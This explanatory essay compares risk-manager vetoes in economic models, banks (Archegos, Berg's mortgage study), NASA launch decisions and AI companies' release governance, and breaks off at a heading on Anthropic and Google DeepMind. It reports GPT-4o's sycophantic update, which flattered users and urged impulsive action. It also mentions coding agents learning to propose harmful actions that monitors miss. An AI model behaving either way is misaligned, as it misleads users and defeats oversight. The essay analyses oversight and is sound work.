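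Suppose the safe project earns 15, while the risky one earns 50 if it turns out good and 10 if it turns out bad. The safe project is better when the chance of a good outcome is below 12.5%. Only the risk manager knows that chance, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, and he recommends the safe project whenever it is below 20%. In those cases the risky project would earn 14 on average, so the chief executive should take his advice.

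Now suppose that a good risky project earns 110 in a boom. The safe project is then better only when the chance that the risky one is good is below 5%. If the risk manager still uses a cutoff of 20%, the risky projects he advises against would earn 20 on average, and a chief executive who ignored that advice would earn 5 more on average than one who followed it.

In Kishore's full model, the chief executive ignores a recommendation of the safe project only some of the time, partly because ignoring it makes the risk manager more expensive to employ. She ignores it more often when successful risky projects are more profitable. This policy can be the best on average but still lead to serious mistakes, because she hears the same advice whether the chance of success is 1% or 19%. The model also includes only the bank's expected profit, so a decision that maximises it may still be bad for people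 outside the bank who would share the losses.

Risk managers may also keep quiet. Kishore considers two risk managers who might each see a warning sign, and a chief executive who will change course only if both report one. A manager loses his job if his report turns out to contradict what she already knows. If each expects the other to stay silent, both do, because speaking up alone would put his job at risk and change nothing. Both might instead speak up, but pay contracts designed to encourage this cannot rule out the silent outcome. The problem arises when the chief executive is so confident in the risky strategy that one warning would not persuade her, as may happen in a boom.

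### How the prospect of refusal changes proposals

A risk manager can improve a trader's choices before vetoing anything. *Financial Risk Management* (Landier, Sraer and Thesmar, 2009) models a trader who can propose a risky asset or a safer one. Each asset makes a profit in one of two equally likely situations and a loss in the other. Both have the same average return, but the risky asset has larger gains and losses. A public signal indicates which asset will make a profit, and is correct with probability q, which is more than one half.

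The trader earns g₁ if the risky asset succeeds and a smaller amount, g₂, if the safer one does. The risk manager earns h₁ or h₂ in the same cases. If an asset fails, neither of them earns anything or pays for the loss. After the trader proposes an asset, the risk manager learns the cost of capital, which reflects the other investments he would have to give up. He approves if his expected pay is greater than this cost.

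Suppose the signal favours the safer asset. That asset succeeds with probability q, so the risk manager approves it if capital costs less than qh₂. The risky asset succeeds with probability 1 − q, so he approves it if capital costs less than (1 − q)h₁. If every cost from zero up to some maximum is equally likely, his chance of approving is proportional to these amounts. The trader therefore does better by proposing the safer asset when

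q × qh₂ × g₂ > (1 − q) × (1 − q)h₁ × g₁

which rearranges to

(g₁/g₂) × (h₁/h₂) < (q/(1 − q))²

The left side is the trader's pay for the risky asset divided by her pay for the safer one, multiplied by the same ratio for the risk manager. If this product is too high, the trader proposes the risky asset whatever the signal is.

For example, suppose q is 0.6, the risk manager earns 1 whichever asset succeeds, and the cost of capital is anywhere between 0 and 1. He approves the safer asset 60% of the time and the risky one 40% of the time. The trader earns g₂ with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 if she proposes the safer asset, or g₁ with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 if she proposes the risky one. She therefore proposes the safer asset as long as g₁ is less than 2.25 times g₂.

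If the risk manager's pay doubles when the risky asset succeeds, he approves that asset 80% of the time, and the limit on the trader's pay ratio falls to 1.125. The table compares these limits with the one that would apply if every proposal were approved.

| Signal accuracy q | Every proposal goes through | Risk manager with equal pay for both assets | Risk manager whose pay doubles with the risky asset |
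|---|---|---|---|
| **0.6** | 1.5 | 2.25 | 1.125 |
| **0.7** | 2.3 | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| **0.8** | 4 | 16 | 8 |

At an accuracy of 0.6, having a risk manager whose pay doubles is worse by this measure than having none. He approves the risky asset more readily than the safer one, which makes the risky asset more attractive to the person proposing assets. Better information helps a lot because it makes both of them expect less from the wrong asset.

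When the condition holds, the trader never proposes the wrong asset. In the example with equal pay, the risk manager still refuses 40% of her proposals, but only because capital is expensive. A count of the bad proposals he blocked would be zero, yet with a pay ratio of 2, she would start proposing the wrong asset as soon as he stopped reviewing her proposals.

#### Riskier assets and capital charges

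The veto can also stop working if markets change while contracts stay the same. Suppose the trader receives a tenth of any profit. The safer asset gains 100 or loses 80, and the risky one gains 200 or loses 180. Her pay ratio is 2, which is within the limit of 2.25. If the risky asset becomes riskier, gaining 250 or losing 230, her ratio rises to 2.5 and she proposes it even when the signal is against it. In those cases, the firm's expected loss on the asset has grown from 28 to 38.

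The firm can counter this by charging more for capital when the signal is against the proposed asset. With a surcharge of 0.2, the risk manager in the example approves the wrong asset 20% of the time instead of 40%, and the limit on the trader's pay ratio doubles to 4.5. With a surcharge of 0.4, he never approves it, so no bonus can lead her to propose it. Landier and colleagues prove that a high enough surcharge always works, but warn that the mechanism fails if the firm bases the charge on market prices that understate risk, which is most likely in a boom, when the charge is most needed.

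Disagreement between the two employees may have a drawback that this model leaves out. Landier and colleagues' *Optimal Dissent in Organizations* (2009) finds that when the person who selects a project and the person who carries it out have different preferences, the first makes better use of information but the second is less motivated.

#### Should a risk manager's pay depend on results?

Landier and colleagues conclude that risk managers should not share much in the profits of the business they supervise. The US Federal Reserve took a similar view in 2011, when it advised banks to make the incentives of risk staff independent of the business they oversee.

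Kupiec (2013) objects in *Incentive Compensation for Risk Managers when Effort is Unobservable* that a bank often cannot see whether a risk manager checked anything. In one example, careful screening raises the chance that a borrower repays in full from 80% to 90%, but the effort is as bad for the risk manager as losing 0.0125 in pay. On a fixed salary, he does better by skipping the work. If he instead receives 0.125 only when the borrower repays in full, his expected pay, minus the value of any effort, is 0.1 whether or not he screens, so a slightly larger payment would make him screen.

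These positions can be reconciled. In the model by Landier and colleagues, a risk manager with "flat" pay earns the same amount if the investment succeeds, whichever asset was chosen, and nothing if it fails. He therefore has a reason to want the investment to succeed, but no reason to prefer a riskier one. A bonus for full repayment can work the same way if it does not grow with the loan's interest rate. A bank could also pay risk managers for catching seeded tests, which would reward careful checking without tying their income to profits.

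#### Collusion between trader and risk manager

Even well-designed pay can fail if the trader has something else to offer. In the earlier example with an accuracy of 0.6, the risk manager earns 1 if either asset succeeds. If the trader earns 10 from a successful risky asset and 5 from a successful safer one, her pay ratio of 2 is within the limit. When the signal favours the safer asset, she expects to earn 1.8 from proposing it and 1.6 from proposing the risky one.

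Now she promises the risk manager a favour worth 0.1 if he approves the risky asset. His chance of approving rises from 40% to 50%, and her expected gain, net of the favour, rises to 1.95, which is enough for her to change her proposal. Her best offer is a favour worth 0.6, which guarantees approval and leaves her with 3.4.

The trader can buy the risk manager's approval cheaply because she has much more at stake than he does. Landier and colleagues show that side payments defeat the veto in more cases as the gap widens between what the two would earn from the risky asset. A bank that cuts the risk manager's share of profits to keep him independent therefore makes him easier to pay off, unless it raises the rest of his pay or limits the trader's bonus.

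A favour to a risk manager can be the prospect of a better-paid job on the trading side rather than money, and the risk manager may hope for that job even if nobody has promised it. Britain's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards found in *An accident waiting to happen* (2013) that successive risk directors at the bank HBOS knew their hopes for career progression lay elsewhere in the bank, according to the extract in Bright Law's *Case study*.

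### Competing to trade first

A firm may drop its checks even if everyone inside it wants the same thing, because checking takes time and a competitor may act sooner. *Risk Management Failures* (Bouvard and Lee, 2019) models many firms searching for the same profitable trade, which disappears once enough of them have taken it. Each trade earns π on average, but its value to a particular firm depends on the risks that firm already holds. With probability ρ, the trade suits the firm and is worth an extra *a*. Otherwise, it adds to a dangerous position and loses money overall. A check reveals whether the trade suits the firm, but takes time *d*.

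If the opportunity lasts for time T and a firm takes time λ on average to find it, a firm that does not check expects to earn

π(1 − e^(−T/λ))

while a firm that checks, and trades only when the trade suits it, expects

ρ(π + a)(1 − e^(−(T − d)/λ))

as long as T is greater than d. Otherwise it earns nothing, because the opportunity has gone before the check ends.

Suppose finding the trade takes a minute on average and checking it takes another minute. A trade earns 1 on average. For 80% of firms it is worth 2, and for the rest it loses 3. Checking is then worthwhile if the opportunity lasts more than about 1 minute 43 seconds. How long it lasts depends on the other firms, because firms that don't check trade sooner and accept every trade. If there is room for 60% of the firms to trade, there are two stable outcomes:

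| | Every firm checks | No firm checks |
|---|---|---|
| **How long the opportunity lasts** | 2 min 23 s | 55 s |
| **Average profit per firm** | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| **Profit of one firm that does the opposite** | 0.9 | 0 |

The firms earn twice as much when they all check. But if none of them do, a single firm that starts checking loses every opportunity to the others, so it has no reason to start. Bouvard and Lee call this a race to the bottom. Their explanation does not depend on reckless traders, badly designed bonuses or the prospect of a government rescue.

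In a boom, the better outcome, in which every firm checks, can disappear. If the average profit in the example rises from 1 to 3 and nothing else changes, a firm earns 2.4 when everybody checks but can earn 2.7 by being the only one that doesn't. All the firms then stop checking, and each earns 1.8. Stronger competition also makes firms more likely to end up not checking. Faster checking helps only if checking speeds up more than finding trades does, because the effect depends on how long a check takes relative to the speed of the market.

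When a check takes longer than the opportunity lasts, such as a one-minute check on a 55-second opportunity, checking earns a firm nothing, however large the loss it might have prevented. The firm will then trade without checking as long as trades are profitable on average.

Bouvard and Lee therefore favour mandatory standards for risk checks over higher capital requirements, which do not end the race. The American market access rule sets such a standard for one kind of check. Every broker must limit its customers' orders, so none can gain speed by dropping the limits. The case for slowing everyone down is weaker when speed benefits others, such as customers who urgently need to sell.

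In an earlier version of the paper, Bouvard and Lee (2016) add traders who can evade their own firm's checks. A firm has to pay bonuses to make traders search for opportunities, and those bonuses tempt them to skip any check that might block or delay a trade. The firm can take back the bonuses of traders it catches, but it catches only some of them. As competition gets faster, a trader gains more by skipping checks, so compliance becomes more expensive to enforce. Traders who skip checks also use up opportunities sooner, which increases the pressure on other firms. Traders may skip even a check that takes no time, because it still blocks some trades they would have been paid for.

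### How far this applies to AI

The models apply most directly to the people around an AI monitor. Someone with a salary and a career chooses its threshold, decides who may override it and answers for delays. If a safety reviewer's bonus or shares gain value when a risky product succeeds, the reviewer's pay ratio rises, as the risk manager's does. A reviewer who hopes to join the product team has the same reason to be lenient as a risk manager who hopes for a trading job. Executives may also listen least to a cautious safety team when new products are selling well, and a company that tests for longer may lose customers to one that releases sooner.

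The models apply less well to the AI agent and the software that monitors it. Neither has a salary, so a company cannot make either more careful by paying it the same amount for every outcome, and the agent cannot offer its monitor a better job. Kishore's argument for splitting the work has a rough counterpart in training, where a single reward for finishing tasks and avoiding harm can produce an agent that does one of them badly. But that problem comes from how developers train the agent, whereas Kishore's result depends on the cost of a bonus.

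Vetoes also deter traders and coding agents differently. The trader proposes the safer asset because she expects a veto to cost her money. A coding agent usually loses little when a monitor blocks a command, since it can propose another one straight away. Developers can penalise the agent for vetoed proposals in training, but it may then learn to propose harmful actions that the monitor misses. A trader can also learn to get harmful proposals past her risk manager, but she already knows what her bonus is worth, so her bank can change her next proposal by changing her contract.

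## What independent risk functions have done in banks

In the models, a risk manager's veto improves investments when the risk manager's pay does not grow with the risks taken. One large European bank came close to testing this when it sent some mortgage applications to a risk manager and let loan officers decide very similar ones alone. Evidence from other banks is harder to interpret because each bank chooses how much power to give its risk staff, and cautious banks may choose differently from reckless ones.

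### Mortgages just above and below the line

*Playing the devil's advocate* (Berg, 2014) examined 76,372 mortgage applications made to a bank between February 2008 and September 2011. A loan officer entered the applicant's details, and software calculated a credit rating and the size of the loan relative to the value of the home. If the combination of the two was safe enough, the loan officer could approve the loan without anyone else's agreement. Riskier loans also needed approval from a risk manager in a central office, and the bank automatically refused the riskiest.

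The risk manager received all the documents but never spoke to the applicant. The bank paid loan officers by how much they lent and risk managers a fixed salary. If too many loans defaulted, people at the bank blamed risk management. Risk managers were implicitly committed to accepting a certain share of applications, to prevent excessive refusals, and they accepted about 80%. In one case, a risk manager refused a loan for an old house that clearly needed refurbishing, because the applicants had not budgeted for the work and could not afford it.

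Loans that a risk manager had approved were riskier to begin with than other loans, and 3.18% of them defaulted within two years, compared with 2.81% of the others. To separate the effect of review from this difference in risk, Berg compared loans just on either side of the cutoff for review. From May 2009, an applicant borrowing 90–100% of a home's value needed a risk manager's approval with a rating of 6 but not with a rating of 5, which is slightly better. Given their ratings, the applicants rated 6 should have defaulted more often, but 2.54% of their loans defaulted, compared with 4.36% for those rated 5. Before May 2009, when neither group needed review, there was no such drop in defaults between ratings 5 and 6. Berg estimates that review cut the odds of default by 66%.

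A second comparison produced a similar result. When the bank extended review to new kinds of application in May 2009, the odds of default for those applications fell by almost 60% relative to applications whose treatment had not changed. Loan officers might have altered some figures to keep applications out of review, so Berg also estimated the effect using the figures they had first entered. This reduced the estimate only from 3.3 to 2.9 percentage points. Berg's 2015 article also concludes that review cut default rates by more than half.

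It is less clear how review did this. Suppose 1,000 loans would produce 50 defaults. If risk managers refuse 200 of them and the default rate among the other 800 halves to 2.5%, only 20 defaults remain. The refused loans must then have included the other 30, which would be hard to pick out without meeting the applicants. Loan officers may also have stopped submitting weak applications. In a 2014 talk, Berg compared risk managers to the Catholic Church's devil's advocate, who argues against making a person a saint. He suggested that the Church rarely rejects candidates because the advocate's presence is enough to enforce appropriate behaviour. The trader in the model by Landier and colleagues changes her proposals for the same reason.

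The default figures cannot be used to tell how much of the effect came from refusals and how much from deterrence. The discussant at that talk, DeYoung (2014), in *Session on "Risk Management"*, called the results large and very robust but wanted to know more about what explained them. Berg found that review helped experienced and inexperienced loan officers equally, so the risk managers' greater experience probably does not explain the benefit. But a second loan officer might have caught some of the same problems.

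The vetoes probably left the bank better off, but by less than the fall in defaults suggests, because refusing loans also gives up income from borrowers who would have repaid. Applications that needed review led to a loan about a third less often than others. If review caused that whole difference and halved the default rate from 5% to 2.5%, the loans not made would have defaulted at a rate of 10% over two years, or about 5% a year. On applications of this kind, the bank expected to recover about 69% of the money after a default, so it would have lost roughly 1.5% a year on those loans, against a typical margin of 1%.

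### Powerful risk officers and the 2008 crisis

Ellul and Yerramilli (2010), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied larger dangers than mortgage defaults, which are small, common losses that appear fairly quickly. They used company filings to build an index of the risk function at each of 74 of the biggest listed banking groups in the United States. A group scored higher if it had a chief risk officer, if that officer was among its five best-paid executives, and if the officer's pay was high relative to the chief executive's. It also scored higher if the directors who oversaw risk had banking experience and met often.

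Groups with a high score in 2006 did better during the crisis of the next two years. They held fewer mortgage securities without government backing, traded fewer derivatives (contracts whose value depends on another asset) and had a smaller share of bad loans. Their shares performed only slightly better than those of other groups.

The researchers also followed the groups from 2000 to 2008. They measured *tail risk* as a group's average share-price loss on the worst 5% of days for the American stock market. A rise of one standard deviation in a group's index was associated with a fall of 0.62 standard deviations in its tail risk the following year. The analysis compares each group with itself over time, so permanent differences between groups cannot explain the result.

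But a bank whose leaders become more cautious may promote its risk officer and cut its risks at the same time. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to rule this out by using each group's earlier risk and other characteristics to predict its index. The link remained, but the method assumes that those earlier figures affect current risk only in the ways they modelled. The index also measures how much risk officers earned, not what their pay depended on, so it does not test the advice to keep their pay separate from profits.

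### When the law required a risk officer

The Dodd-Frank Act, which the United States passed in 2010 after the crisis, let researchers study banks that were required to strengthen their risk functions rather than choosing to. The act and its regulations required listed banks with at least $10bn in assets to have a risk committee on the board, and those with at least $50bn to have a chief risk officer as well.

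*Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) compared banks that had to make these changes with banks that already met the requirements. Share price volatility fell in both groups after 2010, and the fall was no larger at the banks that had to change. The paper also found no jump in risk between banks just below and just above $10bn.

But only 14 banks in the main comparison had to add a committee, and only four had to add a risk officer. At those four, volatility rose by about 23% of its typical level relative to the other banks, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out 2008 and 2009. With so few banks, the study could easily have missed a real benefit or shown harm that was due to chance. The result for committees is somewhat stronger, and Stulz and Tompkins also report that setting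 one up does not reduce a bank's risk on average.

A bank can meet such a requirement without giving anyone the power to refuse. It may also take more risk because it trusts its new oversight. In *Lending and risk controls for BHCs after the Dodd Frank Act*, Degl'Innocenti and Zhou (2023) found that complex banking groups subject to the act took more credit risk afterwards. They suggest that weaker and less independent risk functions may be part of the reason.

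These results contradict Ellul and Yerramilli less directly than they seem to. Balasubramanyan and colleagues point out that the earlier study also counted chief credit and compliance officers with firm-wide responsibility as risk officers. By that definition, every bank in its sample had a risk officer by 2008, so differences in the index at that point came from the officer's pay and from the board.

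### Do risk officers make other managers relax?

In a study of 157 large American banks from 1995 to 2010, Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017) found that banks with a chief risk officer held more of the riskiest derivatives, such as credit derivatives and privately traded options and swaps. According to the University of Toronto, where Pernell works, these banks did not hold more futures and forwards, which are older and safer.

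The researchers propose two mechanisms. The first is that risk managers, who had lost influence in the booming 1990s, regained it by promising to raise profits relative to risk, which led them to favour the new derivatives. The second is *organisational licensing*, in which the managers of trading desks feel less need to police themselves once a senior executive is responsible for risk. A risk officer could then make a bank less safe without approving anything dangerous, if the desks drop more checks than the officer adds.

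Banks may also have hired chief risk officers because they already planned to expand in complex derivatives. Their holdings would then have grown after the appointment even if the officer held them back. The figures for futures and forwards are evidence against the simplest version of this explanation, that these banks were expanding all their trading. But banks may still have hired risk officers because complex products required new expertise, which futures mostly do not. Pressure from regulators gave banks another reason to appoint an officer, although each bank still decided whether and when to do so.

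The Dodd-Frank comparison avoids this problem in principle, but four banks are too few to settle the question. Many Canadian banks also appointed chief risk officers before the crisis, but they had far less trouble with derivatives. Pernell wonders whether their officers had different aims or whether chief executives and investors restrained them. Either way, appointing a chief risk officer was not enough on its own to cause the damage. Licensing is plausible but unproven, because a bank's holdings do not show whether its desk managers became less careful. To test it, researchers would need records of the managers' own checks before and after the appointment.

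| | What differed | Result | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Berg** | Whether a risk manager had to approve the loan | Defaults fell by more than half | Any second reader might have helped |
| **Ellul and Yerramilli** | Risk officer's pay and rank, and the board's oversight | Stronger functions went with lower risk | Banks that become cautious may also promote risk staff |
| **Balasubramanyan and colleagues** | Whether the law made the bank add a committee or officer | No reliable change in risk | Too few banks to detect a change |
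| **Pernell and colleagues** | Whether the bank had a chief risk officer | More of the riskiest derivatives | Banks planning to trade them may appoint an officer |

A risk function may help when it can stop a transaction and do little when it is mainly a title, which would explain the differing results. Only Berg observed that power directly, in mortgage lending, so the evidence for this explanation is much better there than for a bank's largest risks.

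Executives have overruled risk staff on larger decisions. Anton Valukas, the court's examiner in the Lehman Brothers bankruptcy, found that managers had repeatedly exceeded or raised the investment bank's risk limits before it collapsed in 2008. Lehman had moved its chief risk officer, Madelyn Antoncic, out of the post in 2007. Paul Moore, a former head of regulatory risk at the British bank HBOS, told Parliament in 2009 that he had lost his job after warning that the bank was growing too fast. HBOS disputed his account. Such cases become known because the banks failed, so they do not show how often executives overrule a risk officer and turn out to be right.

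### Credit Suisse and Archegos

Risk staff at Credit Suisse agreed to most of what the business wanted, so nobody had to overrule them. In March 2021 the Swiss bank lost about $5.5bn when one client, Archegos Capital Management, could not pay its debts. Archegos invested the fortune of Bill Hwang, a former hedge fund manager. The law firm Paul, Weiss investigated the loss for Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021), which draws on more than 80 interviews.

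Archegos bet on share prices mainly through *swaps*. Credit Suisse paid Archegos when the shares rose, and Archegos paid Credit Suisse when they fell. The bank held a deposit, called *margin*, in case Archegos could not pay. In 2019 Archegos asked for lower margins, arguing that another bank offered them, and Credit Suisse cut its standard rate from an average of 20% of each position to 7.5%. The deposit was also fixed in dollars, so the $7.50 held against a $100 position would cover only 5% of it if the position grew to $150.

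#### Limits that did not stop anything

Two teams watched this risk: one in the business that served Archegos, and credit risk management, which was independent of that business. Credit risk management set two limits on what the bank could lose if Archegos defaulted. The first limit applied to *potential exposure*, a statistical estimate of the bank's maximum loss that ignores the most extreme outcomes. The second limit applied to the loss in a market crash.

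| Date | Estimated loss | Limit | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| **April 2020** | Potential exposure above $200m | $20m | The business was comfortable with the margins |
| **July 2020** | $828m in a crash | $250m | Both teams discussed a new margin system but never introduced it |
| **August 2020** | Potential exposure of nearly $530m | $20m | The bank put Archegos on a list of clients over the limit |
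| **September 2020** | Nearly $500m in a milder crash | $250m | The risk team had agreed to use the milder test |
| **Early 2021** | Still over both limits | $50m and $500m | The risk team had raised the limits |

The bank's guidance capped potential exposure at $10m for a client with Archegos's credit rating, which the risk team had just lowered. Raising Archegos's limit to $50m therefore needed an exception, which the investment bank's chief risk officer approved.

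At the bank in Berg's study, a risky loan needed a risk manager's approval before it could go ahead. Credit Suisse's limits worked as warnings, like the soft blocks at Citigroup, so a client could break one and keep trading unless somebody acted. Staff also had a reason to discount the limit on potential exposure, because both teams began to doubt the figures for every client after the bank changed how it calculated them in January 2020.

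#### Who could have refused

The business could have demanded more margin at three days' notice or ended the swaps on any day, but it did neither because it feared losing the client. The head of its own risk team had spent years in sales, where Archegos had been a client. The traders denied any responsibility for credit risk, skipped credit checks before trading and relied entirely on that team. Organisational licensing predicts this behaviour, although the report does not show that the traders had ever been more careful.

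Around September 2020, an analyst in the independent risk team told his supervisor that the business's own risk team was short of reliable staff and that the people he trusted to "have a backbone" had left. The analyst and his supervisor raised their concerns with the business's team, which assured them it was making progress. More senior risk staff did not support their junior colleagues with any urgency.

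Later that month Archegos came before a new committee for risky clients, which the investment bank's chief risk officer co-chaired. The bank had set up the committee after losing $214m on the default of another fund, Malachite, from which it had earned $6.9m in total. The committee set no deadline for ending the breaches and did not discuss Archegos again for almost six months.

In February 2021 the risk team proposed demanding another $1bn. The business objected that this was "pretty much asking them to move their business", and asked for $750m instead. Archegos agreed to $500m, most of which the bank already held as surplus. Meanwhile, engineers calculated that applying the rules for Archegos's other account to its swaps would require $3bn more. The investigators found no evidence that the business shared this figure with the risk team. The business offered Archegos easier terms that would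 have required about $1.3bn, but Archegos ignored the offer.

The committee met again on 8 March and decided to ask for just $250m if Archegos had made no progress by the middle of the following week. Between 11 and 19 March, the bank paid out $2.4bn of surplus margin that Archegos had asked to withdraw. By then, every payment to Archegos needed approval from both the business and the independent risk team. Either could have refused, but both approved every payment. The bank may have had no legal right to keep that money, but it could have demanded new margin before the surplus was gone.

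If the bank had firmly demanded more margin, Archegos could have paid or taken its business elsewhere. Payment would have given the bank a larger deposit when the shares fell, while losing the client would have meant giving up the fees but avoiding much of the risk. The business side treated losing the client as the worst outcome, and the risk team largely accepted that view. When the risk team argued for a temporary exception to one limit, it warned that a sudden increase in margin could permanently damage the relationship.

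Archegos's largest holdings began to fall sharply on 22 March. Two days later, Archegos told the bank it could not meet the next day's demand for cash. The bank's chief risk officer and the head of its investment bank learned of the situation that evening, and neither could recall hearing of Archegos before. The bank declared Archegos in default on 26 March.

Credit Suisse removed nine executives, punished 23 people in all and recovered about $70m in pay, according to Bloomberg's *Credit Suisse Claws Back Pay as It Faults Staff for Archegos*. The recovered pay was just over 1% of the Archegos loss. The people dismissed came from both the business and the risk function. The bank also introduced minimum margins and set strict deadlines for ending limit breaches.

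## Who can stop a launch at NASA and at AI companies

Credit Suisse had months to demand more margin from Archegos, but the people who decide on a launch usually decide once, close to a deadline and after most of the money has been spent. Whether anyone can stop a launch depends on who has the power to refuse it, who pays those people, what evidence they need and who can overrule them.

### Columbia and the burden of proof

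The space shuttle Columbia took off on 16 January 2003. About 82 seconds later, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. When the shuttle re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, hot gas entered the wing through the damage and Columbia broke apart, killing all seven astronauts. In its report that August, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board said that NASA's organisational culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam.

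Engineers saw the strike on film the day after launch but could not tell how much damage it had done. They wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit. The board counted three requests for images, all unsuccessful. The chair of the team managing the mission asked who had a formal requirement for the pictures, found nobody who did, and ended the effort. To establish a requirement, the engineers would have had to show that the strike endangered the shuttle, and they needed the pictures to show that.

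The board concluded that NASA had inverted the burden of proof. Engineers in a dangerous business should have to show that an operation is safe, but Columbia's managers assumed the foam was harmless unless somebody could prove otherwise. This was a mistake under the cost rule, because a photograph cost little and the possible loss was a shuttle and its crew, so even a small chance of serious damage justified taking the photograph. The board judged that if NASA had known about the damage early, a rescue by the shuttle Atlantis would have been challenging but feasible.

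The managers were confident because shuttles had lost foam on more than 80% of the 79 earlier missions with usable images and had survived every time. Like the Therac-20's injury record, this history could not show whether the design was safe or the crews had been lucky. In October 2002 a large piece of foam hit one of the boosters on an Atlantis flight. The shuttle programme did not classify the strike as an in-flight anomaly, which would have obliged it to deal with the problem before flying again. Columbia was the second shuttle it launched after that strike.

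Safety staff attended the meetings about the foam, but the board found that they went along with the analysis instead of challenging it. They depended on the shuttle programme for resources and could not do their own detailed analyses, so the programme's engineers would nearly always know more in a dispute. NASA had set up a safety office at headquarters after losing the shuttle Challenger in 1986, but it had no direct authority over the shuttle's safety staff and did not control their funding.

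The board therefore recommended an independent technical authority, funded by headquarters and with no responsibility for the programme's costs or schedule. It would set the technical standards, have the sole power to waive them, decide which events counted as anomalies, and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. A vote on launch day alone would be weaker, because a programme that can waive its own standards, or decide that a foam strike is not an anomaly, can remove the grounds for refusing a launch long before the final meeting.

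### How NASA's technical authority has fared

NASA now gives technical authority to its chief engineer, its chief of safety and its chief medical officer, and to staff at its centres who report through them. NASA's rules require these people to be funded separately from the projects they check. They can refuse to accept a technical decision, and an unresolved dispute goes up level by level to the administrator, who runs the agency and makes the final decision.

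In June 2006 the administrator, Michael Griffin, used that power to approve the shuttle Discovery's July flight. At the review before the flight, the chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the chief of safety, Bryan O'Connor, had both recommended against launching until NASA redesigned some foam ramps on the fuel tank that might shed debris. Griffin argued that the foam endangered the shuttle more than the crew, who could shelter on the International Space Station if they found damage, and that a delay would leave less time for later flights. Scolese and O'Connor accepted the decision because the crew could take shelter there. Discovery returned safely.

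The safe landing does not show that Griffin was right, since a launch with a 5% chance of disaster also ends well 19 times in 20. But whatever the outcome, the case differs from Columbia because two senior officials with no stake in the schedule said no on the record, and Griffin had to give his reasons for overruling them and take responsibility for the risk.

In August 2024 NASA decided not to bring two astronauts home on Boeing's Starliner capsule. The capsule had taken them to the space station that June, and several of its thrusters had failed on the way. Boeing was confident that it could bring them home, but NASA's managers could not predict how the thrusters would behave on the return flight, so they decided to send it back empty. Doubt was enough to stop the crewed flight, which reverses the standard that Columbia's managers had applied. Starliner landed without trouble in September,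 so this may have been a false block. Even if it was, a long stay in orbit for two people and embarrassment for Boeing are small harms next to the loss of a crew.

NASA's arrangement still has weaknesses. The technical authorities did not stop the Starliner capsule from launching with a crew. In February 2026 the agency classed the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, and its investigators blamed leadership and culture as well as hardware.

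### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

AI companies release products far more often than NASA launches rockets, and they can withdraw most of them. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. It started withdrawing the update four days later. The update had made the model *sycophantic*: it flattered users and agreed with them whether or not they were right. OpenAI's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), acknowledges that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

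The update scored well on OpenAI's automated tests, and users seemed to like it in small trials that compared it with the old version. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they did not name sycophancy as the problem, and OpenAI's release checks did not test for it. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the favourable results and launched the update, a decision it later called wrong.

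As with Columbia, people had doubts they could not yet support with evidence, and those deciding treated the lack of evidence as reassurance. The favourable numbers were also weaker evidence than they looked. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it believes weakened the training signal that had kept sycophancy in check. It then tested the result partly by seeing whether users liked it. A model that has learned to please people will do well on such a test, so the trial was poorly suited to catching any sycophancy the training had introduced.

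OpenAI promised to block launches over behaviour problems, such as deception, unreliability and personality, on the basis of qualitative signals even when user trials looked good. It also promised to explicitly approve the model's behaviour before each launch, build tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and let volunteers try some updates early. These changes reduce the evidence a doubter needs, but OpenAI's account doesn't name a tester or official whose refusal would be final.

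OpenAI's main procedure for dangerous models, the *Preparedness Framework*, would not obviously have covered this update, which changed the model's personality. The framework, which OpenAI had revised the same month, applies to releases that have a plausible chance of crossing a threshold for biological and chemical, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement capabilities.

### Who decides at OpenAI

Under that framework, staff test a new model and report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a body of OpenAI employees and advisers. The group judges whether the model has reached a dangerous level of capability. A second report describes the safeguards and the risk that would remain. The group can recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones.

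The written rules rightly place the burden of proof on showing that a model is safe, since the group recommends release only if it is confident that the safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, adds that the company has sometimes treated a model as dangerous simply because it could not rule out that it was.

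The group has no veto, however. OpenAI's chief executive, or a designee, makes every final release decision and can accept any remaining risk. Leadership can also decide without the group, which in the framework's words cannot "filibuster". Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, so a member who keeps objecting to leadership's decisions needs leadership's goodwill to stay.

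Under the 2026 document, OpenAI does not deploy a model without further safeguards if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. This rule depends on somebody judging whether the risk is acceptable, and for that the document refers readers back to the earlier framework. The rule is partly enforceable from outside, because California can seek penalties of up to $1m per violation from a large developer that breaks its own published framework.

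The Preparedness Framework also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the release, judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change and remain more protective than its competitor. These conditions would slow but not end the race to the bottom that Bouvard and Lee describe, because two companies could still keep relaxing their safeguards in response to each other, each trying to stay slightly more protective than the other.

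#### The board's committee

OpenAI's board can overrule the chief executive, Sam Altman. Since September 2024, the board's Safety and Security Committee has had the authority to delay a release. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with California's attorney general that the committee could halt a release even if the company's own thresholds would allow it. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee, and Altman is not a member.

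This is the closest thing to a final refusal in OpenAI's published arrangements, because management cannot overrule the committee. Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press in 2025 whether the committee had ever stopped a release. Its members are part-time directors who see what management reports to them, although they can demand more. The Columbia board found that safety staff lost arguments to people with better information and more analysts. A committee with the formal power to win such arguments can still fail to learn that a release needs to be challenged.

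### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

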